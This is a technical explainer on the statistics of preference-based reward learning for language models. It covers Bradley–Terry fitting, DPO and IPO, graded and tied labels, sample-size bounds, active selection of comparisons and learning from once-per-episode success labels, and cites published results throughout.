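When A wins every comparison with B, no finite reward gap fits the labels best, because a larger gap always makes them more probable. But a few unanimous labels are weak evidence of an overwhelming preference. If 80 percent of judges prefer A, three labels will all favor A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair's record is unanimous. Shared features keep the fitted gaps finite unless some set of weights puts every winner above its loser, in which case the data are separable. Scaling up those weights widens every gap and lowers every loss, so the total loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. In a model without features, the loss also has no minimum if the items split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. A large neural network can usually separate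 its training labels, including the mistaken ones.

In practice, training stops while the scores are still finite. The slope of the loss is the prediction error, which shrinks as the gap between the two scores in a pair widens, so the gap grows more and more slowly. For a single pair, ten times as many training steps add only about 2.3 to the gap. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat early stopping as a constraint on how far the parameters can move from their starting values.

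Regularization imposes such a limit explicitly by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. If A won a pair's only comparison and the penalty on the reward gap z is λz²/2, the best fit is the gap at which σ(−z) = λz. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 1.6 and the predicted win rate is 84 percent. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.4 and the win rate is 97 percent. Ten wins in a row at λ = 0.1 also give a gap of 3.4. The labels therefore determine which answer gets the higher reward, but the size of the gap depends on the number of labels and the penalty the developer chose.

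### Why DPO can lose its restraint

If the reward gap between two answers is infinite, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). When the gap is infinite, this factor is infinite for any β, so B's probability falls to zero even if the developer chose a very large β to keep the policy almost unchanged. The probability of any answer that lost all its comparisons also falls to zero, and such answers are common because most answers appear in very few comparisons.

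In principle, training a separate reward model has the same flaw, since Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever a finite one exists. They argue that the separate reward model is safer in practice because developers underfit it, which keeps its scores finite and lets β work as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that training a reward model on binary labels also pushes the gap toward infinity. The protection therefore comes from early stopping and regularization, and a reward model trained for too long would lose it.

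Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and the two-step method both maximize the average log-odds that the policy's answer beats a competing one, minus the penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 98 to 99 percent increases them about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1. Like DPO, it needs no reward model. Let h measure how far training has shifted the policy toward the preferred answer:

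h = log( π(preferred)/π(other) ) − log( π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(other) ).

The two losses for one comparison are

DPO: −log σ(βh)

IPO: ( h − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. IPO's loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it, so a larger β always means a smaller shift.

The table shows the probability of A under each method's trained policy when there are only two answers and the reference model gives each a probability of one half.

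| A's win rate | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With β = 10, DPO's probability for the preferred response rises from 0.61 to 1 when the win rate rises from 99 to 100 percent, while IPO's hardly changes. However, IPO also barely distinguishes a 90 percent preference from a 99 percent one.

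Azar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small policies on samples, though they did not test language models. One test used three answers, A, B and C, with one comparison for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. The DPO policy put all its probability on A at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

Some datasets are built so that the labels never disagree. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes translation models trained on pairs in which a human correction always counts as better than the machine's draft. The researchers chose IPO for that reason.

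### Squared against logistic loss

Agarwal and colleagues took a 770-million-parameter language model that could already summarize Reddit posts and trained it on human comparisons of summaries, using either DPO's logistic loss or IPO's squared loss. Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then judged the new summaries against those from before this training. Both versions improved at a similar rate at first, but the logistic version peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared version kept its gains.

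By the end of training, the average of h was 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. A shift of 73 multiplies the odds between two summaries by more than 10³¹. The logistic loss also made both summaries in each pair far less likely, with the probability of the rejected one falling faster. The squared loss lowered both probabilities too, but only mildly. Neither loss directly prevents this, because both depend only on the ratio between the two probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of IPO. If both summaries become a thousand times less likely, the ratio stays the same and the lost probability goes to summaries that nobody judged.

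Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, which measures how sharply a loss bends. Where a loss is nearly flat, very different policies have almost the same loss, so a low loss is weak evidence that the policy is close to the right one. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap grows, and its curvature at the end of the experiment was 0.00066. The researchers' upper bound on the policy's error rises as the curvature falls. However, the squared loss models the labels less realistically, since it corresponds to the linear link.

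The experiment is good evidence against training for a long time with an unregularized logistic loss, but stopping at 2,000 steps would also have avoided the collapse. IPO also does not always produce a better model. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons labeled by GPT-4 and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.84 before this training, 7.40 after DPO and 6.50 after IPO.

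Another way to give DPO a finite target is to train an explicit reward model first and then fit the policy to its scores instead of to the raw labels, as *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes. This method performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased.

### Strong preferences and untested pairs

Small changes in near-certain preferences can also greatly change the Bradley–Terry model's other predictions. Because log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, the model computes A's log-odds of beating C by subtracting C's log-odds of beating B from A's. If A and C each beat B 99 percent of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 50 percent of the time. If A instead beats B 99.9 percent of the time, its log-odds of beating B rise from 4.6 to 6.9, and the model predicts that A beats C 91 percent of the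 time.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) derived a general formula for this sensitivity in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. The sensitivity is the slope of the link function at the reward gap between A and C, divided by its slope at the gap between A and B. With the logistic link, if A and C each beat B 99 percent of the time, a small change in A's win rate over B changes the predicted win rate of A over C by about 25 times as much. The ratio can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 1, because such a link flattens in its tails.

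Replacing the logistic link therefore changes the predictions but can't remove the problem. If A beats B 99.9 percent of the time and C beats B 99 percent of the time, the probit link predicts that A beats C 78 percent of the time, while the logistic link predicts 91 percent. More labels on A against B and C against B would not show which prediction is right, but a few dozen direct comparisons of A with C would probably give a good indication.

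The problem is worse in practice because win rates are estimated from finite samples. Suppose A and C have each won 99 of 100 comparisons with B. If one of A's wins had been a loss, the predicted chance that A beats C would drop from 50 to 33 percent. If A's only loss had been a win, the prediction would be 100 percent. Measuring such extreme win rates accurately takes many labels.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in a trained language model. They used DPO to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal beat the second 99 percent of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. The data never compared the first animal with the third. After training, the model's preference between those two swung from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data.

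The results only partly matched the theory. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that preference for the first animal rises from 0 to 84 percent between the first two settings, which is most of the total change. Some of the large changes occurred between other settings, and the researchers attribute this to the language model's existing biases and to optimization difficulties.

They describe a trade-off in which modeling strong preferences faithfully makes predictions fragile, while weakening those preferences, as regularization does, loses some of what the judges expressed. Asking judges to rank three or more answers at a time also reduces the fragility, because the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings is sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities, but rankings cost more to collect.

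### Ties and graded answers

A forced choice between two equally good answers gives a random bit, and the logistic loss then pushes the two scores apart. If the judge may declare a tie, one label is enough to indicate that the gap is small. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties with a parameter λ of at least 1:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + λ exp(r(B)) ).

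The probability of preferring B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With λ = 1 there are no ties. With λ = 1.5, answers with equal rewards tie 20 percent of the time and answers whose rewards differ by two points tie 9 percent of the time, so the frequency of ties carries information about the gap in reward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* observes that DPO's objective does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model in particular, so a model with ties can be used instead.

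Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that λ is one more number to tune, that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, and that five levels of preference would require even more parameters. They keep the logistic loss and let the label y be a fraction. A tie counts as 0.5, and "slightly better" might count as 0.75. The loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the label, so the best reward gap is 0 for a tie and about 1.1 for "slightly better".

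This is valid if the mean of the labels equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80 percent. Binary labels have this mean if 80 percent of them are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. Labels that are 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0.5 in the other 40 percent have the same mean but a variance of only 0.06, so each gives as much information about this gap as roughly 2.7 binary labels. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer.

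Companies already collect finer labels than they use. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators for Meta's Llama 3 graded the strength of each preference on four levels. In training, Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded comparisons with the two weaker grades.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of finer labels by treating a strong existing reward model's scores as the truth and generating labels from them at different levels of detail. They trained two small language models as reward models on these labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test whose questions differ from the training data.

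| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties gave most of the benefit. On new examples from the training distribution, all four kinds of label gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other. The gains may be smaller with human judges, because the simulated labels were designed to be right on average, and people may use "slightly better" less consistently.

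A second experiment kept the number of labels fixed and varied the share of ties. Without ties, the Gemma model picked the better answer 94 percent of the time on familiar data, but its average logistic loss was 6.5. Always predicting 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, so Gemma must have been extremely confident in some wrong predictions. Replacing a quarter of the labels with ties cut the loss to 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than two points unless every label was a tie. When every label was a tie, the model could fit the data perfectly by giving all answers the same score, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing or below.

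Kim and colleagues derived graded labels from existing ratings. They set the target probability for each pair to σ(γm), where m is the difference between the two answers' ratings and γ is a constant. Trained on comparisons of Reddit replies, with votes as the ratings, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.23 on MT-bench, compared with 6.49 for ordinary DPO and 6.84 before either kind of training. With GPT-4's ratings, the advantage over DPO was much smaller, 7.53 against 7.40. Graded labels make every target reward gap finite, but the scale of these gaps depends on γ, which the researchers had to tune on held-out data.

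## How many labels are needed, and which are worth collecting?

The number of labels a developer needs depends heavily on which pairs the judges compare, because nearly unanimous labels give only an imprecise estimate of the score gap. Developers can calculate how many more labels such pairs need using Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter.

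### The information in one label

With the logistic link, one label on a pair carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about the score gap, where p is the true probability that a judge prefers the first answer. After n labels on that pair, the standard error of the fitted gap is about

1 / √( n × p(1 − p) ).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0099 for a pair where one option is preferred 99 percent of the time, so one label on the even pair gives about as much information about the reward difference as 25 labels on the lopsided pair. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 labels at 50 percent and about 2,500 at 99 percent.

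The information a label gives about a weight also depends on x, the feature difference between the two answers, and equals p(1 − p)x². If the two answers are identical, judges choose each one half the time, but their choices give no information about any weight because x = 0. If the answers differ in one feature with a weight of 1, the information is 0.20 at x = 1, peaks at 0.44 when x = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at x = 5. At the peak, the better answer wins 92 percent of the time, so the most informative comparison can have a fairly predictable result.

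With several features, each label's information is the matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and the matrices for independent labels add up. For a pair, x is the difference between the two feature vectors, so the label adds information only along that direction. The same formula applies to success labels, with x as the attempt's features and p as its chance of success.

### A guarantee for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the error of the fitted weights shrinks. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that scores are weighted sums of d known features. For each pair in the dataset, take the difference between the fitted score gap and the true one, and let E be the root mean square of these errors. If the pairs cover every direction in feature space, then with probability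 at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ (C/γ) × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Here n is the number of labels, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a fixed constant whose value the proof leaves open. The link function enters through γ, its smallest slope over the score gaps that the model allows. If B is the largest such gap, the logistic link gives

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)).

The printed theorem uses only half this range, but the proof correctly uses all of it, since two scores can differ by twice the largest score.

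Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound on E, and doubling the number of features requires about twice as many labels for the same bound. Extra confidence requires few additional labels, since log(1/δ) is 4.6 for a 1 percent chance of failure and 13.8 for one in a million, while a reward model may have thousands of features. Because C is unknown, a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many labels to buy.

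The proof compares the loss at the fitted weights with the loss at the true weights. The average logistic loss has curvature of at least γ in the directions that the pairs cover, so an error of E in the weights adds roughly γE² to the loss. Only the slope of the loss at the true weights can offset this increase. That slope is an average of prediction errors multiplied by feature differences. At the true weights, the prediction errors are random with mean zero, so they largely cancel and leave a slope of about √(d/n), which can lower the loss by at most about E√(d/n). Since the fitted weights minimize the loss, γE² can't exceed roughly E√(d/n), and dividing by γE gives the bound. The log(1/δ) term allows for unlucky samples.

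When the pairs miss some directions, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant λ to the information in every direction, which adds a term to the bound. They also extend the result to nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, but that bound includes an error that doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave removing this error as an open problem.

Judges can also rank K answers at a time. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and used the ordinary pairwise loss. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimates from this method also converge to the true weights, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples.

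### When a policy trusts the fitted reward

The theorem bounds the average error over the pairs in the dataset, but a policy trained on the fitted reward may prefer answers that rarely appear in those pairs. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which such a policy performs badly, with one prompt, four answers and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
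| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Judges compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and answers 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Answer 2 is one point worse than answer 3 but still wins that comparison 27 percent of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that picks the highest fitted score chooses answer 1 or 2, which are both at least a point below answer 4. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 can't correct the mistake, because both have the same first feature. So the policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.27 for every n, although the published proof gives a bound of only 0.1. The theorem still holds because the misjudged pair is only one of n, so its error barely affects the average.

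Zhu and colleagues repair this with a pessimistic estimate. They consider every set of weights that satisfies the theorem's bound, score each policy by the least favorable set, and choose the policy with the best such score. For a single answer this amounts to

pessimistic score = fitted score − width × √( xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x ),

where x is the difference between the answer's features and those of a reference answer, Σ is the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the compared pairs, and the width comes from the theorem's bound. Take answer 3 as the reference. Answers 1 and 2 depend on a weight that judges have tested once, so their penalty stays large. Answer 4 differs from answer 3 only in the second feature, which n − 1 comparisons have tested, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. With enough labels the pessimistic policy chooses answer 4.

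This method needs data that cover the best policy's answers, but not all the others. For a given level of coverage, its worst-case shortfall is within a constant factor of the smallest any method can achieve. Its penalty is hard to compute for a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model has a similar effect. This is a rough substitute, since an answer can be likely under the reference model and still be unlike any that judges have compared.

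Better data would also solve the problem. If judges compared answers 2 and 3 a hundred times, the chance of answer 2 winning most of the comparisons would be less than 1 in 100,000.

### The curvature factor

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, summarize the effect of the link function with a curvature factor κ. It is the largest value of one over the slope of the link, taken over all the pairs and weights that the model allows. For the logistic link it equals 1/γ, or

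κ = 2 + exp(B) + exp(−B).

The last column of the table gives the number of labels, calculated from the Fisher information, that a pair with a score gap of B needs for a standard error of 0.2.

| Largest score gap B | Better answer wins | κ | Labels needed for that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 130 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 240 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 550 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 3,800 |
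| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 550,000 |

These numbers grow in proportion to κ. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, κ stands outside the square root, so the number of labels that guarantees a given error grows faster, as κ², or about 1,400-fold between B = 0 and B = 5. The theorem covers the worst case, in which every pair is as lopsided as the model permits, but most datasets contain many closer pairs.

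Research on logistic bandits had already dealt with a similar excess. In a logistic bandit, a learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a label, which is a success with probability σ(score). Its regret is the total success probability it loses by not always picking the best option. In 2010, Sarah Filippi and colleagues gave a regret bound that grew as κ√T over T rounds, because their analysis used the smallest slope for every label. In 2020, Louis Faury and colleagues used each label's own slope, as Fisher information does, which moved κ out of the √T term and into one that grows much more slowly with T.

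Two properties of the logistic function make this possible. Lopsided labels carry little information, but they are less noisy, with a variance of p(1 − p). The slope changes gradually, so the slope at the fitted score is a good approximation of the slope at the true score. In 2021 Marc Abeille, Faury and Clément Calauzènes proved that the leading term can shrink to √(T/κ), with κ measured at the best option. A flat curve can therefore help the learner, because errors in the score then barely lower the chance of success.

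Reward learning benefits less from this. Mistaking a score of 5 for a 6 changes the predicted chance of success by less than half a percentage point. That hardly matters to a bandit, but the fitted reward is off by a whole point. Das and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of reward that grows as √κ, whereas the closest earlier bound grew as κ. They believe √κ is unavoidable when maximizing the reward itself. The Fisher information supports this, since n labels on the most lopsided pair give a standard error of √(κ/n).

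### Wide reward ranges and a moving opponent

In online preference learning, the policy produces new answers during training and judges compare them. For large B, κ is close to exp(B), and until 2025 every known bound on the number of labels needed grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the cause is a real weakness in the algorithms. Many of them compare an answer from the current policy with one from a weaker model, often the reference model. Once the policy has improved, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels no longer show which of its answers are best.

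Suppose two answers have scores of 5 and 6, and judges compare each with a weak answer that scores 0. The two answers win 99.3 and 99.8 percent of the time. It takes about 2,000 comparisons for each answer to make the difference between these win rates twice its standard error. If judges compare the two answers directly, the better one wins 73 percent of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50 percent.

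Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent strong by replacing it in stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent policy supplies the second answer, and the learner looks for the policy that beats it most often, with a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate. The policy it finds becomes the next opponent. If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, one stage is enough to improve on it by a fixed amount of reward, so the number of stages needs to grow only in proportion to the reward range.

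The proof then converts win rates back into rewards. If an answer's score is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20B times its shortfall in win rate, where B is now the full reward range. The conversion factor therefore grows in proportion to B instead of exponentially. To come within ε of the best expected reward, SE-POPO needs a number of labels proportional to

d × B⁷ / ε²,

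apart from logarithmic factors.

At B = 5, B⁷ is 78,125 while exp(B) is about 148, and B⁷ remains larger until B is about 21.5. This comparison is crude because it ignores the constants and exponents in the earlier bounds, but it suggests that the guarantee helps most when preferences are extremely lopsided. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, which generally isn't true of a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores. Chen and colleagues extend the result to broader classes of models in an appendix.

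Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three training rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, SE-POPO scored 40.1 percent, compared with 38.2 for XPO, an earlier exploration algorithm, and 36.1 for repeated DPO. The win rates were much closer under the judge used in training, which they consider the more relevant test, at 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4 percent respectively. A separate experiment with repeated DPO tested the choice of opponent. After the third round, a policy trained on pairs of its own answers had a win rate of 91.2 percent, compared with 89.4 for one trained on pairs that included an answer from the original model. This agrees with the theory, though the difference is small.

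Work from 2026 has improved other parts of these bounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for answer pairs whose features differ in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. In the same three-round setup, this method scored 41.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.1 percent for Chen and colleagues' method. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where running the code decided which program was better, it solved 18.8 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for Chen and colleagues' method.

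The theoretical gain is less clear. Zhang and colleagues' regret bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights. They replace a term of d√T with √(dT/c), where c is the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction. They present this as an improvement when the comparisons are varied, but they also assume each feature difference has length at most 1, so c can't exceed 1/d and the new term is never smaller than the old one.

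*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies a learner that samples from its current best policy, with no exploration bonus and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its regret grows only logarithmically with T. Unlike the bound in an earlier analysis, this one doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many times a learner's predictions can be badly wrong for a given class of reward functions. It still contains a factor of η × exp(2η), where η = 1/β and β is the penalty coefficient. This factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and almost 5 billion at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

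### Choosing the next question

A learning system can choose each question based on the answers so far, instead of collecting labels at random. Researchers call this active learning. Das and colleagues give an example in which random prompts fail. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 prompts test the same feature difference and one prompt tests another. Twenty random labels will probably miss the unusual prompt. The fitted weights then rank its two answers the wrong way round, which loses 6.9 points of reward on that prompt. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, so they count this as a serious failure. Averaged over all the prompts, the loss is only 0.007, so the example matters most when a bad answer to a rare prompt has serious consequences.

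APO adds up the Fisher information from past labels in a matrix H, then selects the prompt and pair of answers whose feature difference x has the largest √(xᵀH⁻¹x), which is approximately the standard error of the score gap. The experiments omitted the logistic slopes from H to save computation, so APO chose pairs whose feature differences were poorly covered by the data, regardless of how predictable the judge's answer was. In a test on 5,000 pairs of film-review texts labeled by a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on the 5 percent of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent.

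Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that rules of this kind consider only how uncertain a score gap is. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 2 to 6, it is already clear which answer is better. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better, and asking about that pair is more useful for learning the order. Their method therefore distributes labels to minimize the largest ratio of standard error to score gap. The number of labels required depends on the gaps in the problem, and Zhao and Jun prove that its main term is within a constant factor of the best possible when the gaps are bounded.

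This approach can use most of the labels on close pairs. If each pair's labels are informative only about that pair, it takes about 1,600 labels for a reward gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error, and about 20 for a gap of 1. Choosing the worse answer in the close pair lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. Labels on close pairs are worth collecting if the reward model has to rank every pair correctly, which is Zhao and Jun's goal, but a developer who only wants a good policy could use them better elsewhere.

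*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. Its two new selection methods favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier work had found such pairs good for fine-tuning language models. The resulting datasets gave similar or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Fisher information partly reconciles the two approaches, since the most informative comparison for estimating a weight can be one where one answer has a 92 percent probability. Beyond that point, a larger gap makes the label less informative about the weight, so any further benefit must come from how the language model trains on the pair.

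A predicted win rate of 50 percent can also mean two different things. The judges may really be divided, or the system may not yet know which answer they prefer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, distinguish these cases with a rule based on information gain. The system keeps many candidate reward functions that fit the labels so far, and scores each question by

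entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally plausible. If one gives A a 95 percent chance of winning and the other gives it 5 percent, the average prediction is 50 percent and the expected information gain from a label is 0.71 bits. If both predict 50 percent, the gain is zero, because neither answer would help the system choose between them.

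Keeping many versions of a neural network takes a lot of computing resources, so Zhou and Biyik restrict the uncertainty to 200 combinations of the network's parameters. They tested five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and synthetic labels. Of the three rules they tested for selecting questions, only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. When they switched to labels from many human annotators, none of the five methods predicted the labels well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, which their model does not represent.

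The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They used the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000 labels about the original model's answers. The team reports that earlier work on active exploration had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. They extrapolate that a million labels would replace a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction.

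The tenfold saving has several sources, so the comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing better questions. Asghari and colleagues' system also learned from fresh answers throughout training, and a small constant added to the training signal prevented the collapse they saw in earlier online methods. The judge was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it drew every label from the Bradley–Terry formula. The saving could be smaller with human judges if their choices don't follow that formula.

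## How is success on a whole attempt modelled?

Someone watching a robot fold laundry can easily tell whether the clothes end up folded, but would struggle to put a number on each movement of the gripper. A success label records only whether the attempt succeeded, and its underlying score applies to the whole trajectory. A developer can use such labels to train a policy to succeed as often as possible, or to estimate the underlying score and train a policy to maximize it. These goals sometimes require different policies.

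### One bit per episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, analyze a learner that gets one bit at the end of each attempt and no other feedback. Each attempt, or episode, lasts H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. The bit is 1 with probability

P(success) = σ( w · φ(τ) ),

where φ(τ) lists d known features of the trajectory τ, and w holds the unknown weights. The feature list has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B. In the simplest case there is one feature for each combination of state, action and step. Features can also describe the trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot ever dropped a shirt. The learner's regret is again the success probability it loses, now added up over N episodes.

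Before each episode, the algorithm fits the weights w to all earlier labels by minimizing the logistic loss plus a penalty of half the squared length of w.

It then calculates how far each trajectory's predicted chance of success could be from the truth. This confidence width is

√κ × β × √( φ(τ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(τ) ),

where Σ is κ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past episodes, κ is the curvature factor, and β grows with d, B and the logarithm of the number of episodes. The width is small for trajectories whose features resemble those of many past attempts. With high probability it holds for all trajectories and all episodes at once.

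The learner must also estimate the chance that an action moves it from one state to another, which it does by counting. It gives each pair of state and action a bonus, which is √((H + S)/n) after n tries, apart from logarithmic factors, and is capped at 2. The H appears under the square root because the future value of a state can depend on how the learner reached it, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the estimates have to be reliable for every possible history.

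Finally, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest average, in the estimated environment, of

min( predicted success + confidence width, 1 ) + transition bonuses.

The learner runs this policy for one episode and records the trajectory and the binary feedback. The policy is optimistic because the learner leans towards assuming that unfamiliar trajectories will succeed. If one fails, the learner loses one episode but improves its estimates.

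Chatterji and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is with high probability at most

[ H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) × (d³ + B^1.5) ] × √N + (H + S)HSA.

Because of the √N, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average loss per episode. The terms H√((H + S)SA) and H² come from having to learn the environment. When a learner sees a reward after every step, the best possible regret grows as √(HSAN), and with 10 states and 10 steps the first of these terms is about 14 times that. The term with κ and d comes from having to learn the weights. Doubling the number of features multiplies it by about 11, and raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies √κ by about 5. (Chatterji and colleagues write κ ≤ exp(B), which is too low by a factor of up to four, but this affects only the constants.) The last term doesn't grow with N.

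The theorem shows that one bit per episode is enough to learn from, but its constants are too large for practical use. With a single feature and B = 3, the confidence width stays above 1 for more than ten trillion episodes. Until then, the algorithm cannot rule out that any given trajectory is certain to succeed.

Chatterji and colleagues used a much simpler method in their experiment. An agent moves around a 10 × 15 grid for 30 steps and succeeds if it spends the last three at or right next to a goal. They trained a small neural network on 30 trajectories per update with REINFORCE, which makes the actions from successful episodes more likely. The agent learned to reach the goal, although the method estimates no weights and has no exploration bonus. On a harder task, random early attempts might never succeed, which would leave REINFORCE with no successful episodes to learn from.

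### Succeeding often or scoring high

Maximizing the chance of success is different from maximizing the expected score. Suppose one policy always gets a score of 2, while another gets 0 or 5 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average score, 2.5, but the sure score succeeds more often:

sure score: σ(2) = 88%

gamble: ½σ(0) + ½σ(5) = 75%.

The logistic curve flattens as it rises above zero, so going from 2 to 5 adds only 11 percentage points to the chance of success, while falling from 2 to 0 subtracts 38. Below zero the curve steepens as it rises, so a policy that is likely to fail can improve its chance of success by taking risks.

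The best action can therefore depend on what has already happened. Suppose the last step of an episode offers either a sure +1 or an even gamble on −1 or +3. Both add 1 on average, so a policy that maximizes the expected score has no reason to prefer either. The chance of success depends on the score accumulated so far:

| Accumulated score | Success with the sure +1 | Success with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
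| −5 | 2% | 6% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | 98% | 94% |

A football team that is behind in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason.

A policy is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and the step number. If the state doesn't include the accumulated score, no Markovian policy can follow the table. Suppose half of all episodes reach the last step with a score of −5 and half with +3. Always taking the sure gain succeeds 50 percent of the time, and so does always gambling. A policy that uses the score succeeds 52 percent of the time. The improvement is small in this example, but because the accumulated score can matter, the optimistic policy is very hard to compute.

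### A version that a computer can run

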